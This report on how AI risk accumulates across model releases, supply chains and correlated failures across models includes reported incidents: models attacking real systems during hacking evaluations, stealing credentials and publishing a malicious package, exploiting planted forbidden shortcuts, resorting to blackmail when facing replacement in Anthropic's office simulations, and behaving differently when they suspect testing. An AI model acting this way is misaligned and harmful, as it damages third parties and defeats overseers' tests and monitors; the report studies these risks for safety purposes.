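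The difficulty is that every release becomes part of the background against which people judge the next one. Suppose the risk today is 100 on some scale and a new model adds 10%. The risk is now 110. Another model adds 10% to that and brings it to 121. After ten such releases the risk is

100 × 1.1^10 ≈ 259

or about 2.6 times where it began, although each reviewer saw an increase of only 10%. The increases also grow in absolute terms, since the first release adds 10 points and the tenth adds almost 24. If five companies made two releases each, every company could truthfully say that its own two had raised the risk by 21%.

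A fixed baseline prevents this drift. If no release could take the risk more than 50% above its original level, the fifth release would fail because it would bring the total to 161. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological help works roughly like this. But the company's clause on relaxing safeguards after a competitor's release can allow the drift, because it makes the competitor's model part of the comparison.

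Anthropic has compared new models with its own earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic therefore produced no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8. The critic argues that some of Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, similarly concluded that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low".

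If a company has already examined a more capable model thoroughly, it can reasonably spend less time on a less capable one. This saves unnecessary work, though it is not a formal marginal-risk test. The company still has to test each model's behavior, because a less capable model may be more likely to misbehave.

A broad label can also hide gradual change. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's rating of that model's alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again called the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the increases, but a reader who saw only the label would think nothing had changed. Without numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much further the risk could rise and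 still be called "very low".

The factor of 2.6 is also based on the assumption, which may be wrong, that new models add to the danger of the old ones. If each release replaced an older model and cut the risk by 10%, ten releases would leave about 35% of it. Astra is much better than Sol at breaking into computers, which adds to the risk, but much less inclined to overstep its instructions, which reduces it. Replacement is least likely for open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. Their developers can't withdraw them, so a less safe model stays in circulation after safer ones appear.

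### Cascades along a supply chain

The calculations so far have treated each deployment as a separate source of risk. But a deployed system usually combines components from several suppliers, and the risk may come from how they interact. Neumann and Singh (2026) study cascades between components in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They define a component as anything that shapes the behaviour of the whole system, such as a model, a safety filter, a database or a set of stored user preferences.

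Their example is a chatbot that an employer provides for mental health support. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and the employer's database adds the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service reads all of this and judges that it is a mental health crisis. That triggers a crisis plan, which goes with the messages to an open-weight language model that writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. The employee was having a stressful afternoon, but is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

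It's hard to say which part failed. The database retrieved relevant messages. The outside service might score well on a standard test, yet lean towards "crisis" when the input includes a week of late-night complaints that the employee never meant as part of the request. The language model received a crisis plan and wrote a suitable answer, so its developer would probably pass it. A tester who tried the finished chatbot might notice that it files too many reports, but Neumann and Singh point out that such a test often can't show which components caused the problem.

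Nobody in this chain can easily see all of it. The seller of the crisis detector doesn't know what its customer does with a "yes". The developer of an open-weight model may not even know that the employer is using it. The employer sees the most, but it can't look inside the detector, which may itself contain several models and filters from other suppliers. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because the software around the model remains private. Agents will make the chain even harder to see, because an agent may search for a suitable tool while it works and choose a different one the next day. The chain that an auditor examined may then no longer exist.

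Even the supplier of the central model can't always see the whole task the model is being used for. According to OpenAI's account of its monitoring, when a customer's software sends requests without a lasting conversation identifier, OpenAI can still check each request, but it can't connect them into a full sequence of actions or pause the conversation automatically. The customer's software may be combining these requests into a long task that OpenAI sees only as individual steps.

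Neumann and Singh's paper makes a conceptual argument, with the chatbot as an illustration. It doesn't measure how often cascades happen or how much harm they do. Neumann and Singh accept that companies already test their finished products, but argue that these tests cover the uses developers have in mind and may miss interactions with systems that the developers don't control or know about. Their argument can't show how much the tests miss.

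The Astra tests do provide some evidence for a narrower point, that a component outside the model can change what the model does. In the imitation offices, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests. When OpenAI added instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. The same instructions made little difference to Astra, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI's users get these instructions by default, but a business that wrote its own might get quite different results from the same model. It also couldn't assume that instructions that worked well with one model would work as well with its successor.

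The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even larger effect from a change of wording. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In real use, these instructions are often written by a customer, who has no reason to know that one sentence matters so much. AISI adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently on a real network.

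### What European law means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act addresses "systemic risk" one model at a time. It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm, for example, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that model's systemic risks.

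The definition does cover risks that spread. If a leading model contains a dangerous flaw and thousands of companies build on it, its developer has to take the consequences into account. But the risk has to start with the capabilities of a powerful model. Suppose that hundreds of landlords in a city use small AI models to set rents, each designed to charge a little more than the local average. Rents would climb steadily, because every increase raises the average that the other models respond to. All of these models could be far below the threshold, and a test of any one of them would show it doing what its owner asked. The problem would be systemic in the financial sense but not under the Act, because no model's high-impact capabilities caused it.

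Writing the law this way is practical because a regulator can find the developer of a large model, ask for its test results and order changes. It is much less clear whom the regulator should approach about the rents, because each landlord controls one small part of the process and no supplier controls all of it. The Act has separate rules for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, but they also mostly apply to one system at a time. A company can therefore comply fully with its duties on systemic risk while risks between systems go unexamined. This is easy to overlook because both kinds of risk are called "systemic".

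### The case for testing single models

Testing one model at a time has strengths that would be hard to match when testing a whole ecosystem. The first is that it makes somebody responsible. In the workplace chatbot, every supplier can blame another, but when Astra broke into a browser in OpenAI's own laboratory, OpenAI clearly had to act. It encrypted the stored versions of the model, tightened access to them and paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards.

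People can also repeat a model test with a different model, but they can't rerun a month of the real economy that way. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut in each. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Because both models faced the same tasks, OpenAI could be fairly sure that the difference came from the models.

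Some dangers are also present wherever a model is used. A model that can write a working attack on a hardened operating system can do so for a bank, a ministry or a criminal. Testing before release can reveal that ability while one company still controls all the copies. And an improvement to a shared model reaches everyone who uses it. In the 20-deployment example, cutting each system's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would lower the combined chance of an accident from 18% to under 10%, without anyone having to map the connections between the systems.

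This defence holds better for what a model can do than for how it will behave. A successful attack in the laboratory proves that the model has the ability, but good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, particularly if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, had three days to examine Astra for deception and sabotage. It found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI likewise warns that Astra's clean record on the planted shortcuts doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in real use.

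Model tests are thus worth keeping, and Neumann and Singh present audits of cascades as a complement to them. At present, though, nearly all the effort goes into model tests. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe evaluations of model capabilities as "almost ubiquitous", though of very uneven rigour, and state that audits of system safety and organisational safety "are not common". They use "system" broadly, to include the people, procedures and incentives around the technology, as well as how several AI systems and humans affect one another. Such an audit might check whether an engineer's warning reaches someone who can stop a launch, or whether a service keeps working safely when one of its components fails.

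That is the judgement of a large group of experts, not a count of audits, so it can't show exactly how rare they are. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have assessed safety this way for decades, which suggests that such audits are rare in AI more because of access and incentives than because methods are lacking. A developer can evaluate its own model whenever it likes, but to audit the workplace chatbot, an investigator would first need the employer and the seller of the crisis detector to open their records at the same time.

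## Do models from different developers fail in the same way?

A second AI model adds protection only if it gets some of the cases right that the first gets wrong. Suppose a hospital checks every prescription with three models from different developers, and a dangerous prescription reaches a patient only if all three miss it. Each model misses 10% of dangerous prescriptions. If the models fail independently, all three will miss one dangerous prescription in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

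Now suppose that all three models learned from a reference work that omits certain drug interactions, and that these interactions account for 40 of every thousand dangerous prescriptions. All three models miss all 40. On the other 960, each model independently misses 6.25%, which is 60 prescriptions. Each model still misses 100 in a thousand, so a test of any one of them gives the same 10% as before. But all three now miss the same prescription about 40 times in a thousand instead of once:

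0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³ ≈ 4%

The omission is a *common cause*, a single fault, input, supplier or training choice that makes several systems fail together. The 4% is the *joint failure rate*, the share of cases on which every system in a group fails.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Researchers usually compare models two at a time and measure how strongly their errors are correlated. This would have revealed a problem in the hospital, where any two of the models miss the same prescription in 4.4% of cases, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. But errors can be independent between every pair of models without being independent across the whole group.

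Suppose models A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong half the time. In every row of this table, the listed patterns are equally likely:

| Joint failure rate | Which models are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; A and B; A and C; B and C |
| 1/8 | None; A; B; C; A and B; A and C; B and C; all three |
| 1/4 | A; B; C; all three |

In each row, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. This is the rate expected if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three models are never all wrong on the same question in the first row, and they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions in the last row. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that for three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs can determine how often they all fail together.

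A majority vote can still be unreliable when the joint failure rate is zero. In the first row, two of the three models are wrong on three questions out of four, so the majority is right only 25% of the time. In the last row, it is right 75% of the time. The hospital needs to know the joint failure rate because it stops a prescription if any model objects, but a service that follows the majority needs to know how often most of its models are wrong.

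### How often models share mistakes

Some early evidence comes from commercial systems that predate today's chatbots. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study that compared nine text, image and speech systems, from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on 11 datasets from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one system became more accurate, the improvement went mostly to people whom the other systems already handled correctly, so the people whom every system failed gained less than the rise in average accuracy suggested.

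*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models, mainly using two public leaderboards that record models' answers to exam questions. On one, HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the other, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random.

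After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than pairs from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. But one pair from different companies, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 HELM questions that both got wrong (about 22% of the total). The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

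They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. This could mean that the leading models are converging on the same blind spots, but faulty answer keys would also make their errors look more similar. A faulty key would mark two flawless models wrong for giving the same correct answer. As models improve, questions with faulty keys make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

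To see how shared errors might affect job applicants, the researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who all offered the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, the chance of an applicant getting no interviews would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. The gap between 0.3% and 20% doesn't measure unfair rejection, because some of those applicants were unsuited to the job and 20 careful human recruiters would have turned them down too.

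In a second simulation, each of 30 employers could hire only one person. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could choose. The employers did worse, because the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired. Employers did best with the newest models, which were more alike than randomly selected models but also more accurate, so variety can hurt employers if it means using less accurate models.

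Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that grader models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company. An AI that monitors another model at work could miss problems for the same reason.

### When every model is wrong

Even when two models share many errors, a third may catch them, so the rate at which all models fail together has to be measured separately. Chen attempted this in a June 2026 preprint, a paper not yet formally reviewed by other researchers. The study covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a joint failure rate of 5.2%.

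Chen compared how often every model failed on the same problem with the rate predicted from failures in pairs of models. The calculation gives each model a hidden score on each problem and counts the model as wrong when the score falls below a cut-off. It assumes that the scores follow bell curves, with correlations that match how often pairs of models fail together. It predicts that every model fails on 2.1% of problems if all pairs share one average correlation, and 2.3% if each pair has its own. The real rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). The gap widened as Chen added models, which is what a common cause would produce.

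Seventeen problems are limited evidence for this. Chen estimates that the true joint failure rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A problem with a faulty answer key also looks the same as one that no model can solve. If ten of the 17 were faulty, the other seven would be about as many as expected from the pairs. The result also depends on the method. An earlier version of the analysis measured correlation between right and wrong marks instead of between hidden scores, and found an excess of 32 times.

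The format of the questions made a large difference. On every one of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Random guessing would almost certainly produce the same result, because the chance of 52 guesses among four options all being wrong on a given question is about one in three million. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the options, there were 10 that every model tested got wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore greatly underestimate how often models fail together on work that doesn't come with a list of possible answers.

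These results partly support the hope that models will catch one another's mistakes. The best single model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, while 94.8% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. But achieving that gain requires knowing which answer to trust. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained a program to choose the best of 15 models for each question. It captured only about 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from no gain. Voting among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than using the best of the three alone. When the models were about equally good, voting among three different models beat voting among three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points.

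Joint failure can be much more common in specialised work. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. On 35.7% of the 1,586 decisions drawn from clinical guidelines, no model was fully correct. The models did particularly badly when they had to choose the right guideline pathway before reasoning about the next step. A program scored the answers by fixed rules, partly by counting shared words, so it may have rejected some good answers, but two cancer specialists who checked a sample of 225 items largely agreed with its scores.

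The other 419 decisions came from published cases of colorectal cancer, where an answer counted as correct if it matched what the patient's doctor had done. On 66.4% of these decisions, no model was correct. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could disagree with the doctor and still give sensible advice.

Models from different developers also make correlated errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves. If three good forecasters each give an election upset a 20% chance and it happens, all three are off by 80 points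 in the same direction, though none of them reasoned badly. The models are also old, so 0.77 may not describe current ones.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

To claim that models agree too much, a researcher must first assume how much independent models would agree. This assumption is called the *null model*. For the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues assumed that when a model gets a question wrong, it picks at random among the wrong options. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some questions are harder.

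Differences in difficulty alone can make models fail together much more often than their average error rates suggest, even if one model's mistake on a given question makes another's no more likely. Suppose three models are always right on the same 80% of questions, and each has an independent 50% chance of being wrong on each of the rest. Each is wrong 10% of the time, like the models in the hospital. All three are wrong together on 0.2 × 1/8 = 2.5% of questions, which is 25 times the 0.1% we would get by multiplying their average error rates.

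Researchers in software reliability worked this out long before language models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a formula in the tradition of Eckhardt and Lee, who studied why separately developed programs fail on the same inputs. For two systems, it is:

chance that both fail = (chance that A fails × chance that B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B. In the coin-toss example, the product is 1% and the covariance is 4%, so two models fail together 5% of the time. People also make mistakes on the same cases. Ghanem recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

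*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) turns this into an objection to the leaderboard findings. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' study. The paper uses *item response theory*, a method from exam design that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, then uses them to calculate the chance of a correct answer. A teacher might suspect copying if two strong pupils both failed an easy question, but not if two pupils both failed the hardest question in the exam.

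In symbols, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(aθ + d), where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how much ability matters on that question, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues estimated θ, d and a from the leaderboard data. They then scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracted the predicted chance of success, and checked whether two models' remainders were still correlated. When two models both fail a question, each has a remainder of −0.2 if its predicted chance of success was 20%, and −0.95 if it was 95%. The second case counts much more heavily as a sign of something shared.

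Once the null model accounted for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the apparent shared failure might therefore just reflect hard questions.

The objection goes further, because Jo and colleagues prove mathematically that a flexible enough null model can explain away any pattern. In the hospital example, an analyst could call the 40 omitted interactions impossibly hard instead of blaming the reference work. Since every model fails on those 40 and the failures on the other 960 are independent, the null model would then fit perfectly, leaving no excess for the reference work to explain. The analysis of the leaderboards had some of this flexibility because it gave every answer option its own difficulty, so a mistake that many models had learned could pass for a trap in the question.

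The same weakness can hide shared failure where it exists. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models, 40 of which used the same method, called a random forest, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the analysis included only the random forests, they appeared to fail independently, because the analysis classified any case they all got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other kinds of models, some of which got those cases right, the forests' shared errors became visible. OpenAI's models on HELM also appeared to fail independently until the comparison included other developers' models.

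The excess on HELM may therefore be low because the models fail independently once difficulty is taken into account, or because they are all so alike that the data cannot reveal their similarity. Jo and colleagues could not tell which is true. Adding a few unusual models might settle the question, but adding more similar ones would not.

### What remains of the claim

The answer was clearer in the Hugging Face data. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters, which matched their developers and model families rather than their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They concluded that the data have some shared structure beyond what difficulty explains.

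Comparisons between pairs of models are also more reliable than comparisons with chance, because every pair answered the same questions. The Google and Writer models gave the same wrong answer almost every time, while the average pair did so 60% of the time, and the difficulty of the questions can't easily explain that gap.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in this way. They first collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how alike the models' writing was. A compression program stores repeated patterns in less space, so two texts with similar patterns compress to a smaller size together than two unrelated ones. The researchers adjusted for how often each character appeared so that the measure reflected the order of the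 characters. They then tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer.

The researchers' null model accounted for how tempting each wrong answer was, based on the other 36 models. On a scale of shared failure where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible excess, the pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and the pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.086. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs whose writing differed more still tended to share fewer failures (rank correlation −0.216). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly negative on only four.

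The relationship is modest, but it supports the idea that some models offer more independent checks than others. It doesn't show how far the whole group's rate of shared failure exceeds chance. The null model used each model's overall error rate, so failures that coincided only because a question was hard could still count as excess. Tieman and Markou also tested only pairs, not whether a group of dissimilar models would perform better together.

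Comparing models with people can help distinguish a shared blind spot from a hard case, which statistics alone cannot do. In another part of the work that Stanford HAI describes, three models and two dermatologists assessed 656 images of skin conditions. The models all succeeded or all failed together more often than the baseline predicted on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference, so the images of darker skin were probably not just harder for everyone. However, two dermatologists are a small comparison group.

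Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and some groups of models share more mistakes than task difficulty explains. The evidence supports this narrower claim, not everything the "60% against 33%" comparison suggests. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many more mistakes the leading models share than difficulty would explain.

The choice of null model matters to the hospital because it affects the remedy, though it makes no difference to a patient whose dangerous prescription gets past all three models. If certain prescriptions are hard for any model, replacing one of the three with a model trained differently won't help, and a pharmacist should check those cases. If the models share a gap that came from one reference work, replacing one with a model that learned from another source could help.

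### Why models might resemble one another

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation, since developers draw on much the same public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically that a gap in shared data can make models fail together, just as a shared mistake can. Suppose a condition affects one patient in a thousand and a model learns from 1,000 patient records. The chance that none of the records includes the condition is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If three developers train on the same 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that none of their models has seen a case. If each developer collects its own 1,000 records, that chance falls to 0.37³, or about 5%.

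A single shared set of 3,000 records would also bring the chance down to 5%, so sharing data is less of a problem when there is enough of it. But retraining on the same records can't add information that is missing from them. Cohen and colleagues distinguish failures caused by missing information from errors caused by randomness in training, which new training runs can reduce. Their theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers. Language models learn from far more text, and for them the greater danger may be that information about a rare group is present but wrong.

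Shared data may also pass on human errors. Spiro compared the three models' forecasting biases across five subject areas with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned people's biases, but with only five subject areas, the correlation could be a coincidence.

Similar training methods may also cause models to fail in the same way. If the people who rate answers during training at different companies all prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, the companies' models may become overconfident in similar ways. The income experiment gives some support to the idea that method matters as well as data, at least for the simple models it tested. All 57 models trained on the same data, yet the random forests shared errors that set them apart from the other kinds of model.

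Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation. The new model can acquire the older one's mistakes along with its skills. Two companies that never exchange anything could therefore sell models with the same faults if both trained their models on the outputs of the same third model. Distillation could produce a match like the one between the Google and Writer models, but there is no public evidence that it did in that case.

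No study here separates these causes for the leading models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but those models also share data, methods and staff. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to train models that differ in only one ingredient at a time, or see training records that developers mostly keep private. For now, a buyer who chooses models from different companies can't be sure they will fail differently. Ghanem makes this point about standards for checking software, which count a separate organisation as an independent checker even if it uses the same underlying model as the software's author.

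### From wrong answers to harmful behaviour

Exam results mostly reflect what a model knows, while many safety failures depend on what it does with its knowledge. A shared error in an exam therefore doesn't imply a shared safety failure. Two models may make the same mistake in chemistry but respond very differently to a request for help with a weapon. Two others may answer every chemistry question correctly and both help with the weapon.

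The two overlap most clearly in computer security, where shared mistakes are themselves a safety problem. Ghanem describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs contained vulnerabilities. The models differed only slightly in how often they produced vulnerable programs, and they made broadly the same kinds of error, so an organisation would have gained little security by switching between them. Ghanem also cites two preprints from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents' programs often failed together.

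In the cancer study, all nine models failed on many of the same decisions, but some failed in more dangerous ways than others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended going ahead when they should have stopped to ask for more information three to five times as often as the other seven. A hospital that knew only the joint failure rate would miss this difference. It would also miss it by looking only at overall scores, because the two models scored no higher than the rest.

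Even models from one developer can behave very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to exploit the forbidden shortcuts that OpenAI had planted, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If a developer can change a harmful behaviour that much between two models, shared data and methods don't make the behaviour inevitable.

Anthropic's 2025 study of 16 models is the best-known test of one kind of harmful behaviour across developers. It placed the models in simulated offices where, for example, a model with access to company email found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every developer in the study resorted to blackmail or other serious misconduct in at least some runs. Because the models were tested in the same situations, this is more direct evidence of a shared safety problem than any exam.

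It does not provide a joint failure rate, though. Suppose one model resorts to blackmail in 80% of runs of one scenario and another does so in 90%. Those figures show that the scenario often leads both models to misbehave, but not whether they would misbehave in the same situations across a wide range of office work. The null-model dispute also applies here, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals. Even independent models would often fail together in such a scenario, as they would on a very hard exam question. Measuring shared misconduct would take many scenarios, including ordinary ones that give the models an easy alternative to misbehaving.

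Deliberate attacks make overlap more dangerous than these averages suggest. Inputs designed to mislead one model sometimes mislead others, particularly if the models have a common origin. An attacker can also keep trying until something works on all of them. If the hospital's three models failed independently, an attacker trying dangerous prescriptions at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one past all three. With the gap from the shared reference work, the average would be about 25.

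## How can one fault reach many AI users through shared suppliers?

Two otherwise unrelated AI models can stop working at the same moment because they run in the same data centre. The hospital that checks each prescription with three models would lose all three checks if the models shared a data centre that failed, even if each model missed different errors. Rival developers buy many of the same things, from chips to safety tests, so a fault at one supplier can cause several competing products to fail.

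### What rival products share

A supplier's fault may be an outage, or a corrupted component that still works but passes a defect or hidden code to everything that uses it. It may also be a wrong judgement, meaning a mistaken answer or test result that other people rely on. Users usually notice an outage within minutes, but a wrong judgement can go unnoticed for months because it looks like a right one.

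| Shared layer | What it provides | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that train and run models | A shortage, which acts like a slow outage; less often, a design flaw in every copy |
| Cloud regions | Groups of data centres in one area | An outage |
| Model hubs | Sites where people share models and data | An outage or a corrupted component |
| Software libraries | Ready-made code that programmers add to their own | A corrupted component |
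| Base models | Models on which other companies build products | An outage, or the same wrong judgement in many products |
| Testing firms | Evidence about what a model can do | A wrong judgement |

El Español's *La IA o los desastres naturales multiplican los riesgos económicos* (2026) describes a study by the London School of Economics and the Swiss Re Institute, part of a company that insures other insurers. The study found that three providers controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, counting all cloud computing and not just AI. It also found that 88% of Taiwan's semiconductor plants are in zones of extreme earthquake risk. Chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep working after an earthquake there, so AI users would probably face higher prices and longer waits before any service failed.

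A supplier's market share doesn't show how far one fault would reach, because cloud companies divide their services into regions, partly to keep a local accident local. On 19 August 2026, a storm shut down the cooling at the data centre that hosts one region of Nebius, an AI cloud company. The halls overheated within about two hours and equipment began to switch off, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). A customer with a working copy in another region could have used that instead.

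A fault can also reach many AI users through a company that hardly anyone would list among the leading AI suppliers. Cloudflare, for example, carries and filters web traffic for other companies. When a badly built query crashed its system for limiting bots, ChatGPT went down too, Lawler reports in *Cloudflare explains Tuesday’s outage that temporarily took down ChatGPT*.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, ranked the features of AI that could make those threats worse. ESRB (2025) put the difficulty of monitoring AI first and concentration among a few providers second, ahead of many firms using similar models.

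### Concentration and correlation

Insurers have reason to look for shared suppliers, because one fault could bring them claims from hundreds of customers at once. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns in a report that such losses are hard to estimate with existing methods, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

In November 2026, the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published *The AI resilience challenge*, a study of this problem. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes the problem's two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. Concentration means organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption hits them all. Correlation means separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, designs or ways of making decisions, even if their suppliers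 are different.

Concentration and correlation need different investigations. A bank can uncover concentration by asking its suppliers where their models run and whose components they use, but to uncover correlation it would have to test the models on the same cases. The researchers expect correlation to come to light slowly, through insurance claims, complaints, regulators' interventions and lawsuits that involve apparently unconnected organisations, and there may never be a single breakdown that reveals the link.

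The study is based on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Zurich commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, and an insurer has a commercial interest in the risks it insures. People who handle claims and write policies for many industries are well placed to suggest where hidden connections might lie. But interviews can't measure how often different AI systems fail together, so the study adds little on that question to Kim and colleagues' benchmark comparisons. It is more useful as an account of what experienced risk managers think companies overlook.

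### One testing firm, several developers

In the summer of 2026, a shared supplier of safety tests caused real damage. Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, builds simulated networks for several leading developers. In its "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Some of these networks were connected to the real internet, although the models' instructions ruled that out.

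*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the fullest account. In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target in four runs, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that never made it stop.

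In the second incident, a testing fault led to a corrupted software component. Claude Mythos 5 read fictional setup instructions for employees that included installing a nonexistent software package. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

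In the third incident, an internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the application was real.

OpenAI and Meta also had trouble with Irregular's tests. In OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), a model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. In early August, Meta confirmed that Irregular was involved in an incident with one of Meta's models (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular would not tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients.

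Two other incidents that summer had different causes. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Mythos 5 attacked real software developers during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### How long nobody noticed

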